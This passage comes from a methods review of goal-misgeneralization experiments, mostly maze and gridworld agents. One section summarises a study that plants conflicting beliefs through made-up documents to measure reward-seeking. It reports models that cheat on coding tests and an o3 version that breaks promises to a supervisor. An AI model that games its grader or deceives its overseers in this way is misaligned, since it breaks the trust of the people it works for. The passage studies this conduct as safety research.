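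Brown and Young also fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its average error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a guess that gave every outcome the same probability. On the full data, a version that considered only the last stage had a clearly higher error than the full model (0.204 against 0.151), which supports the finding that early goals persist. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well (0.153), so order explains only a little of the variation.

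### Measuring learnability before the main experiment

The most direct way to compare two features is to train on each of them alone. Marty and colleagues did this with their digits by shuffling every feature except one, so that only that feature could predict the label. An experimenter with a maze of coloured shapes could proceed as follows:

1. To measure shape, reward the agent for reaching a cross of any colour, and put an object of a different shape in the same maze.
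2. To measure colour, reward it for reaching a red object of any shape, and add an object of a different colour.
3. Use the same network, training algorithm, number of levels and number of steps as in the main experiment, with several training seeds.
4. Record how many steps the agent takes to reach a fixed success rate, such as 90%, and what its success rate is at the end.
5. If the balance between the features is not the desired one, change the size or contrast of the objects and measure again.
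6. Train a few agents on the ambiguous levels and check that they prefer the expected feature.

Each maze needs a second object. Without it, an agent could succeed by walking to whatever object it saw, and the runs would measure only how quickly it learns to navigate. In CoinRun, one set of runs would reward collecting a coin at a random position, and the other would remove the coin and reward reaching the end of the level.

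How easy a goal seems to learn can depend on whether we measure learning speed or final success. In one of Paren's experiments, Transformers trained on 80,000 strings of 18 digits still performed at chance after 10,000 steps, but got every test example right after 100,000. A short trial would have made this pattern look impossible to learn. Marty and colleagues combine speed and success in one number, the total extra error that a network makes before its performance levels off. For an agent, the equivalent would be the total reward it misses over that period.

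Measuring both features while they predict the same label is less informative. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label, so the measurement mixes how easily the shortcut is learned with how reliably it predicts the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another one.

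The evidence that single-feature runs predict which feature wins comes mainly from classifiers. Brown and Young calculated their saliences from the agents' choices in the tests, and did not check whether learning speed would have given the same ranking. The last step is therefore necessary. An agent may also learn a feature easily when trained on it alone but fail to learn it when another feature already earns the reward.

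### Matched and skewed pairs

With these measurements, the experimenter can choose two features that are about equally easy to learn or two that differ widely. A matched pair is better for studying preference, for example whether a different network or an earlier stage of training makes agents favour shape, because small influences are easiest to see when the choice is close to even. In Brown and Young's model, widening the gap between two objects' values by 0.5 raises a 50% preference to 62%, but a 95% preference only to 97%. Of their features, red and diamond would be a fairly close match. However, agents trained from different seeds may well learn different goals when the features are matched, so the experiment needs more runs.

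Testing a remedy requires agents that reliably pursue the proxy, and a skewed pair is better for producing them. If colour were the intended goal, a black cross would be a good training object, since "cross" is more than five times as strong as "black". The extra input grids for the dish in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze create this kind of skew, which Hermann and colleagues would call amplification through redundancy. Too much skew can make the test unfair, because a remedy that corrects a moderate bias may fail against an extreme one.

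One objection to a skewed design is that it builds in its own result, because an agent can be expected to learn a proxy that is far easier for the network to learn than the intended goal. The objection is right about frequency, since the share of agents that misgeneralize in such an experiment depends on the features the experimenter chose. That share is weak evidence of how often the failure would occur in a system that nobody had designed to fail. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals in complex tasks, which would make a skewed pair realistic, but a maze that already contains the skew can't be evidence for that expectation.

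Despite this objection, the experiment can still provide evidence about whether the agent stays competent in the new situation and whether a remedy works, because choosing an easy proxy guarantees neither. It can also show how much leakage is needed to overcome a bias of known size. These results are more useful if experimenters publish the single-feature measurements and repeat the experiment with at least one matched pair. If a remedy works for the matched pair but fails for the skewed one, readers have some idea of how strong a preference it can overcome.

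## Changing the environment so that the goals separate

If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the test must change something so that they require different behaviour. The best-known example is moving the coin in CoinRun. Experimenters have also changed how many objects a level contains, how long an episode lasts and how a question is structured. In one experiment, the agent itself caused the change.

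### Which part of the environment changes

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of the agent-environment interaction that can change. The list was not designed for goal misgeneralization, but it helps show which changes can separate two goals.

| What changes | Example | Use in a goal experiment |
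|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | The coin in CoinRun lies somewhere new | The usual choice, because the rules and the reward stay the same |
| What the agent observes | The sphere-visiting agent sees the world upside down | Risky, because it can destroy the agent's skills, as it did here |
| How the trained policy runs | The network runs at lower numerical precision | Little, because it alters the agent and not its situation |
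| The effects of actions | The agent can walk through CoinRun's end wall | Can tell similar proxies apart, such as "reach the wall" and "move right" |
| The reward | Coins stop earning points | None, because it changes the intended goal itself |

Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers state which part of the environment they changed and by how much, and limit their conclusions to the changes they tested. An agent that still fetches the coin after researchers move it might ignore the coin after a different change.

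### More keys than chests

For their keys-and-chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

During training, the agent never met a level with more keys than it could use, so "collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" led to much the same behaviour. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward and so reduced its discounted return.

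The agent's return was much lower in the test than in training, but comparing returns can be misleading because an agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer. If that number is lower in the test levels, even a perfect agent will earn less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by changing from 3 keys and 10 chests in training to 10 keys and 3 chests in the test, which kept the maximum at three. They also recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying. An agent that carries more than three has collected keys it can't use.

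The shift in the keys-and-chests experiment both adds keys and removes chests. When chests are scarce, an agent is less likely to find one by chance, so its return could fall even if it did not pursue surplus keys. Levels with 3 keys and 3 chests would help separate the two effects. If the agent does well there but badly when the same mazes contain 10 keys, the surplus keys are responsible.

Unfamiliar quantities can also hurt performance by themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, then tested them on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. These agents did not earn the high returns that all the others earned on the test levels, even though their training had given them no reason to overvalue keys.

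### Longer episodes

In Monster Gridworld, the game with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episode. The game takes place on a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each remaining monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, which makes it slightly faster than the agent. The researchers later recalled that the agent at first learned to run from the monsters instead of picking up shields, and that they solved this by making the monsters faster.

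Monsters seldom ran out in the 25-step training episodes, so the goal "always prefer shields to apples" scored about as well as "prefer shields while monsters are present". In the 200-step test episodes, shields became worthless once the monsters were gone, which separated the two goals. The agents kept collecting too many shields.

Agents trained on 200-step episodes are an important control because they show that the same kind of network can learn the intended behaviour. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, as did agents trained on 100-step episodes. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off, so too little training probably doesn't explain the difference. For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained agents from ten seeds, discarded the best and the worst,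 and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. This makes the averages steadier but hides how much individual runs can vary.

The longer episodes may have changed more than whether monsters were present. The agent can carry up to ten shields and sees how many it has. It probably seldom built up a large stock in 25 steps, so an unfamiliar number of shields might have affected its choices in the longer episodes. An experimenter could check this by running some 25-step test episodes without monsters.

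### When the agent changes its own situation

In Tree Gridworld, where Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, nobody changed the environment at all. The grid measures 10 × 10 and holds at most ten trees, each worth 1 point. If n trees are standing and n is below ten, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
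|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Chopping down the last tree therefore earns 1 point and then leaves the agent with almost nothing to chop for a very long time.

The agent learned continually on 256 copies of the grid, without episodes or resets. At first it rarely chopped a tree, so there were usually ten standing. As it improved, trees became scarce, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" began to require different behavior, and most of the grids lost all their trees.

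Because the agent was still learning, its policy and its surroundings changed at the same time. To separate them, Shah and colleagues took copies of the policy from different points in training and tested each one with a fixed number of trees, replacing every tree as soon as the agent chopped it down. They scored each copy by its "affinity" for trees:

affinity = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

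A score of 0 means the policy collects no more trees than a random one, and 1 means it collects as many as a policy that always goes for trees. Around the time of the first collapse, the agent still pursued trees when only one to three were left. Later its affinity at those numbers fell to nearly zero, and the trees recovered. By the end it mostly left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. These details come from one run chosen at random, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently and the agent could not recover.

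Researchers disagree about whether to call this a distribution shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distribution shift" for a shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. A collision alarm that works well causes such a shift, because it helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. If a crash-prediction program trained on summer data encounters snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the snow would have fallen anyway.

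Wibowo and colleagues, by contrast, count something as a shift only if the process that generates the agent's experience has changed. New situations that the agent encounters because its policy has improved do not count, so Tree Gridworld contains no shift by their definition. The broader definition is more useful for studying goals, because an agent can reach a situation where two goals diverge without anyone changing the rules.

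### Goals that lie on a spectrum

In both grid worlds, the agent could have learned any of a range of goals. Suppose a Monster Gridworld agent behaves as if a shield were worth s apples when no monsters are around. The intended goal has s = 0. An agent with s between 0 and 1 would make only small detours for shields, and an agent with s above 1 would prefer a shield to an equally close apple.

Short episodes do little to determine s. Suppose that monsters are absent for 2% of the steps in a 25-step episode, and that an agent's taste for shields costs it 0.02 apples per step during that time. It loses

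25 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.01 points per training episode.

If monsters are absent for 150 steps of a test episode, the same habit costs it

150 × 0.02 = 3 points.

The loss is 300 times larger in the test than in training, although the agent's preference has not changed. Training would remove a strong preference for useless shields only if it were sensitive to a loss of about a hundredth of a point per episode.

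The agents trained on 25-step episodes fell somewhere in the middle of this range. They collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields, but they did not match the agents trained on 200-step episodes. A yes-or-no verdict would hide this intermediate result. A better measure, based on the affinity formula, assigns 0 to the agents trained on 200-step episodes and 1 to a script that always goes for shields. If the 200-step agents collect 4 shields after the monsters are gone, the script collects 20, and the agent under test collects 12, then the agent under test scores (12 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.5. An average of 0.5 can also come from half the agents scoring 0 and half scoring 1, so the experimenter should report the score for each training seed separately.

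### Changing the structure of a question

A language model can show the same kind of failure without further training. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples. In each one, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

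The examples therefore fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask at least one question before answering". The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns, and the researchers used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generally did the right thing with one or three unknowns, but with none it tended to ask needless questions. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, for example, it asked for the value of 6, then correctly answered 8 once the user had supplied it.

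The prompt's opening instructions said that expressions could have "zero or more unknown variables", so the prompt described the intended behaviour as well as giving examples of it. But removing the unknowns also changed the form of the conversation. In all ten examples the computer's first reply was a question, and Gopher may have copied this pattern. "Ask at least one question" describes its behaviour well, but the experiment doesn't show that the model valued asking questions. Gopher is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

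### Testing several sizes of change

The researchers learned more by varying the number of unknowns than they could have from a single test. The model would have looked perfect if they had tested only expressions with two unknowns. Testing only expressions with none might have suggested that it couldn't adapt to any new number of unknowns, but it succeeded with one and three. That success also ruled out the proxy "always ask two questions".

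A dose-response curve plots behaviour against the size of a change. Experimenters can vary the training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the leakage rate, or they can keep the trained agent fixed and vary the test. Shah and colleagues did both in CoinRun, training agents with different ranges of coin positions and testing each agent on several ranges. Such tests can show whether an agent fails as soon as the coin leaves the range used in training or only when the coin is much further away.

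The way an agent's return changes as the environment gradually changes can also help to identify its goal. Suppose an experimenter gradually raises the number of keys from three to ten in mazes with three chests. An extra key never lowers the best possible return, because the agent can ignore it or pick it up on the way. A competent agent that wants to open chests should therefore do at least as well as before. An agent that first gathers every key will take longer with each added key, so its return should fall steadily. If the return falls because the agent can't cope with a crowded maze, the agent should also become worse at collecting keys.

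The average curve across several agents can be smooth even if each agent switches abruptly, for example when five agents switch from chests to keys at five different points. Plotting each agent separately will show this.

### Rules for a clean shift

These experiments suggest some rules for designing a test:

1. Change as few features as possible. Hubinger's proposed test moved the arrow and enlarged the maze at the same time, which would make a failure harder to explain. When Shah and colleagues gave their sphere-visiting agent a misleading partner, they also stopped the partner from dropping out partway through episodes, as it sometimes had in training.
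2. Keep every object recognizable. The keys and chests in the many-keys levels are the same objects as in training. A new colour, like the green that Brown and Young added for their tests, is reasonable in a study of how preferences extend to new objects, but if an agent ignores a lone green target, it may not have recognized it as a target at all.
3. Keep the intended goal attainable, for instance by leaving out mazes in which walls cut off the cheese.
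4. Make the two goals require visibly different actions.
5. Never train on the test levels. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues used the first 99,999,999 generated levels for training and later ones for testing. The experimenter also shouldn't use test scores to decide which saved copy of an agent to keep, since this would favour copies that happen to pursue the intended goal.

The first and fourth rules can conflict. Moving the cheese one cell away from the corner is a small change, but a mouse heading for the corner may still pass over the cheese on the way. Moving it across the maze separates the goals clearly but also changes the length and direction of the route. The experimenter can compare the results with those from training-style mazes in which the cheese is in the corner and the route is equally long.

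Tree Gridworld can't satisfy the fifth rule, because the agent learns from every situation it encounters. Testing saved copies of the policy, which no longer learn, largely solves this problem.

### Can a shift be too large?

A sceptic might find these results unsurprising because any system will behave oddly if its surroundings change enough. An agent that has hardly ever seen a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn what to do in one. On this view, the experimenter has simply tested the agent on something that training did not teach it.

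If someone trained an agent in mazes and then put it in CoinRun, its failure to collect coins would reveal nothing about its goal. A failure is informative only if the agent could have learned from its training what the intended goal would require in the new situation. The intended behaviour must therefore be a natural extension of something the agent has already done for reward, using objects and skills it already knows. Training doesn't have to favour the intended goal over the proxy, since the design depends on leaving that open.

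Monster Gridworld meets this condition well because the agent had already collected apples for reward, and apples do not change when the monsters disappear. The keys-and-chests agent had likewise opened chests for reward many times, and Gopher's instructions covered expressions without unknowns.

Tree Gridworld is a more doubtful case, because the first collapse could reflect ignorance of how the environment works as much as a wrong goal. Before it, the agent had little experience of grids with few trees, so it had little chance to learn how slowly trees grow back when few are left. An agent that wanted the most wood in the long run but did not know this could also have cut down the last tree. The actual agent later learned to chop sustainably, but only after it had experienced the shortage.

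A large shift does not always make behaviour erratic. For example, the agents that Brown and Young trained chose fairly consistently even between unfamiliar pairs of objects.

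## Tests that put the intended target and the proxy side by side

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. An experimenter can't separate a yellow line's colour from its shape this way, because they always move together. To find out whether an agent follows colour or shape, the experimenter has to use a two-target choice test, which splits them between two objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem, and shows which one the agent reaches first.

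The test is also useful for goals that are already separate. An agent that wanders past a lone red line may be lost or may not care about red lines. If it passes the line and goes straight to a yellow gem, it isn't lost. The result is only relative, though, because an agent that picks the gem may also value the line or may not have noticed it.

### The line and the gem

Langosco and colleagues placed a yellow diagonal line at random in each training maze, so that no location could serve as a proxy. In the test, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Considering only sampling error, the true rate would be between about 82% and 94%, so the agent was clearly not choosing at random. The 89% doesn't apply to the 2021 version by Koch and colleagues, which used a yellow star and a red gem.

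The 102 trials leave out cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Such cases arise because the mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares and the agent can't go around an object in a corridor. An even-handed rule would also leave out mazes in which the gem is on the way to the line, since an agent heading for the line would touch the gem first.

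### Objects the agent could not see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the agent preferred the gem. They started with the original code and noticed that the game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about half of the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels.

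An agent with no preference would therefore have seemed to favour the gem. Suppose it goes to the only object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so the agent reaches the gem first in

50% + (80% − 50%) / 2 = 65% of levels.

This holds whether or not the two objects tend to vanish in the same levels. So poor visibility could explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

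Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze:

- They redrew the line and the gem in identical pure colours. In the original, the two yellows differed slightly and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.
- They made every maze 5 × 5, which kept the shapes visible to the agent.
- They removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- They let either object end the test episode, with a different reward for each. The agents were no longer learning, so the reward only recorded which object they had reached.

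A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed and tested each one on the same 1,000 levels.

The experiment measured how often an agent reached each object first and how long its episodes lasted. Episodes averaged about 4 steps for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one. An agent heading for a line also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

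### A preference for one colour channel

The simpler maze reproduced the original result: most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line. If the agents had simply valued yellow more than the line's shape, changing the line from red to green should have made little difference.

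The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image reaches it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so the network could learn to find a yellow line in either of those two grids, and the reward didn't favour one over the other. Against a black background, the choice of channel determines which test objects the agent can see:

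| Channel the agent relies on | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Visible |
| Green | Invisible | Visible | Visible |

When an agent that relies on the red colour channel is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem, so it goes there and appears to follow colour. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both objects. If it picks the one with the familiar shape, it appears to follow shape.

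To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely reliance on one colour channel, which could change with the training seed.

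The channel explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split roughly evenly. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so reliance on that channel doesn't explain why many agents chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain it either.

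Some agents behaved very differently from the rest. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

### When shape wins instead

Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour, although their agents also trained with PPO in small mazes. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
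|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 × 5, no dead ends | 8 × 8, each cell a wall with 20% probability |
| Agent's view | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Training objects | Lines, mostly yellow | Crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue |
| Reward | 10 for reaching the object | 1 for reaching the object, −0.1 for any other step |
| Network | IMPALA, a deep convolutional network | A shallower one, with three convolutional layers |
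| Training seeds | At least 100 per training setup | 1 per training history |

Resolution could explain much of the contrast with the original line-and-gem maze, where objects cover one to four pixels and have almost no recognizable shape. It is a weaker explanation for the contrast with the simplified maze, where each square is about 13 pixels wide, compared with 16 in Brown and Young's mazes.

The background may matter more. A red cross on a black background appears only in the red channel and a blue cross only in the blue channel, so a network that has learned to find one may miss the other. On a white background, both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so a network that relied on that channel would treat them as the same object and seem to follow shape. Brown and Young's walls were black, so their floor had to be lighter, and this may have contributed to their result. Repeating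 the experiment with a different floor colour would test this.

Brown and Young point out that shape also outweighed colour in earlier work on convolutional networks, but they attribute the finding to the kind of network they used and don't claim that it holds for others. Neither study supports a general rule about whether agents prefer colour or shape.

### Confounds and how to control them

A choice between two objects can depend on things other than the features the experimenter wants to compare.

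| Confound | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The agent reaches the nearer object first | Run each maze twice, with the objects swapped |
| Side | The agent favours a direction it often took in training | Swap the objects |
| Crossing paths | The agent touches one object on its way to the other | Provide a second route, and measure contact with an invisible object |
| Visibility | One object is smaller or fainter in the agent's view | Inspect the shrunken image and test each object alone |
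| Background | Textures hide some colours more than others | Use the same plain background for both, then repeat with other backgrounds |
| Termination rule | Only one object ends the episode, so the agent may touch both | Let either object end it, or record only the first contact |
| Number of objects | The agent has never seen two objects at once | Test it with two copies of the training object |

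Swapping the objects controls for both distance and side. Suppose an agent always goes to the nearer object, and the gem is nearer in 70% of the mazes, so the agent picks the gem 70% of the time. If the experimenter reruns each maze with the objects swapped, the agent will pick the line in every maze where it first picked the gem, and the gem in every maze where it first picked the line. Across both sets of runs, it will pick the gem exactly 50% of the time. Swapping can't correct for poor visibility, because an object that the agent can't see will be just as hard to see in the other position.

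The last confound is easy to overlook. One of the agents trained to reach a white line did much worse when a maze contained two white lines, even though both were familiar. If an agent like this did badly with a red line and a yellow gem, the cause might be the presence of two objects rather than their unfamiliar colours and shapes.

### Reading indifference

An agent that reaches two objects equally often may value them equally, be unable to tell them apart, go to whichever is nearer, or wander until it bumps into one. Episode length helps to identify wandering. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had no preference between the red line and the yellow gem but still finished quickly, so they were navigating competently to one or the other. Comparing each maze with the version with the objects swapped would show whether they chose the nearer object.

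An even split across a group of agents may also hide strong individual preferences, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted a separate dot for each agent.

Even a strong preference is hard to interpret until the experimenter has tested each object alone. Suppose an agent reliably chooses the yellow gem over the red line:

| Red line alone | Yellow gem alone | Likely meaning of the choice |
|---|---|---|
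| Goes straight to it | Goes straight to it | The agent will pursue either object and prefers the gem |
| Wanders | Goes straight to it | The agent may not recognize the line as a target |
| Goes straight to it | Wanders | The layout or the presence of two objects may have caused the choice |
| Wanders | Wanders | The test gives little evidence of either goal |

The second row describes an agent that can't detect the red line because it relies on the green channel. Calling its behaviour a preference for colour over shape would be misleading, because the agent had no real choice between the two.

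If an agent goes straight to an object presented alone, that doesn't prove it values the object's colour or shape, because it may go to anything that isn't a wall. A test with an object that shares neither feature, such as a blue gem, would show whether it does. Brown and Young's scoring method also allows for weak interest in both objects, because it treats reaching neither as a third option competing with the other two.

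An agent can also avoid an object. If an agent that fully prefers one object still chooses it only about 80% of the time, because it sometimes touches the other by accident, then a higher score suggests that the agent is steering around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line chose it more than 80% of the time over a blue or green line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have mistaken the other lines for walls.

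### Place against object

A choice test can also set an object against a place. Langosco and colleagues trained one of their maze agents with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. If it lies on the way to the top right corner, the agent's behaviour reveals little about its goal, because reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require the same route. The informative mazes have a decision square, a junction where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

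Peli, a member of the research group Team Shard, ran this agent in 10,000 random mazes. Only 5,239 had a decision square, so the rest couldn't separate the goals. In the mazes that could, the agent got the cheese 71.4% of the time. The result depended on the layout, so that rate doesn't establish that the agent mostly wanted cheese.

Peli used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how the probability of an outcome changes with other measurements, to predict whether the agent would get the cheese. Three distances stood out:

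- The agent was less likely to get the cheese if it was many steps from the decision square.
- It was also less likely to get the cheese if it was far from the top right corner in a straight line.
- A long straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese may have reduced the chance further, but the evidence for this was weak.

Together, these distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing that the agent would get the cheese was correct in 71.4%. An earlier analysis included a fourth distance, between the decision square and the top right region. On its own, this distance was slightly less accurate than always guessing "cheese", and Peli concluded that its apparent effect was a statistical artefact.

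In random mazes, cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line, so the two kinds of distance are hard to separate. Team Shard therefore edited some mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but left the straight-line distances unchanged, the agent reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

In these edited mazes, they looked at the probability that the agent's first move from the decision square was towards the cheese. This is a better measure of preference than whether the agent eventually reached the cheese. The agent picks its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong turn even if it prefers the cheese just as strongly.

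A single percentage can't summarize this agent's preference, because its choices depend on distance. A test set with the cheese mostly near the top right would make it look like a cheese-seeker, while one with the cheese mostly at the bottom left would make it look more like a corner-seeker. Reporting the choice rate at several distances would avoid this problem.

### Cue-conflict images

Vision researchers use a similar test for image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96% of the time, but ResNet-50, a standard network trained on photographs, named it only about 22% of the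 time.

This score leaves out answers that name neither category. A network that fails to recognize most of the images can still seem to have a strong preference if the few answers that count mostly name the texture. The same problem would arise in a maze if the experimenter counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object.

Burgert and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. They suppressed shape, texture or colour separately, rather than making two cues compete, and measured how well networks could still classify the images.

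A cue conflict shows which cue a network follows at the strength each has in that image, while suppression shows how much the network depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. An experimenter could do both with a maze agent by giving it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, then testing it with a grey line alone and a yellow blob alone. If the agent still finds the grey line easily, it can use shape, even if it follows colour when the two conflict.

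### A choice between two sets of preferences

For a language model, the two targets can be what its grader wants and what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested which side a model took when it believed these conflicted. Stating the conflict in a prompt was unreliable because a model might not believe it, or might recognize the test and change its behavior, so they fine-tuned the model on made-up articles, memos and other documents that described the conflict as fact.

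An early version of the method, which changed the model's belief about only one party, failed because it gave much the same result whichever party the model read about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, describes a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model read that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to comply, so it adopted the style.

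The final version puts two parties in direct conflict:

1. Choose two ways to do the same thing, such as building a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

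The result is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer comprehensions

If a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time in both copies, its gap is zero. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Reversing the preferences cancels out the model's existing habits, much as swapping two objects in a maze cancels out the effect of distance.

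The researchers also matched the amount of text about each party, the number of documents and their tone, so that neither party's preferences would be more prominent. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, because the model being tested might then simply have copied the behaviour.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader, but it means the sign of a gap does not always show which party a model was trained to please.

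Redwood Research supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

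| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before the fine-tuning, so most of its gap came from a sharp fall in broken promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Both rates for the early version were well below its original rate, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty whichever party favoured it. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

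The evidence that reward seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The test also ranks only the parties the researchers included, so another source of instructions could influence the model more than any of them. Differences between the documents could favour one party and distort the size of a gap, but they are less likely to explain a gap that grew while the documents stayed the same.

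A gap near zero on a new model is especially hard to interpret. It could mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that the documents and training failed to give it beliefs it would act on. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the test worked reliably. Even models that could state the new beliefs when asked directly sometimes failed to recall them during a task, which left them in the same position as a maze agent that can't see the red line.

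## Showing that the agent has not simply lost its skills

An agent that scores badly in the test levels may be pursuing the proxy, but it may also be stuck, unable to reach the target or unable to see it. An experimenter who wants to call the result goal misgeneralization has to consider three separate claims:

- The agent still acts competently in the changed situation.
- It could achieve the intended goal there.
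- It can perceive the intended target.

Evidence that an agent has one skill may not show that it has another. A CoinRun agent that dodges every saw on its way to the far wall is clearly competent, but it might still be unable to jump to a coin on a high platform or tell a coin from the background.

It is unclear what counts as a bad score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward but doesn't formally define "low". Shah and colleagues don't give a reference value either, though they show a random policy for comparison in two of their examples.

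### Two definitions that can disagree

Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test,

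- the system has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues leave out the requirement that the agent keep its skills. Their definition requires only that the reward be low and that the pursuit of some goal explain the agent's path better than a fixed rule without a goal. They even introduce the failure with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" after someone moves it.

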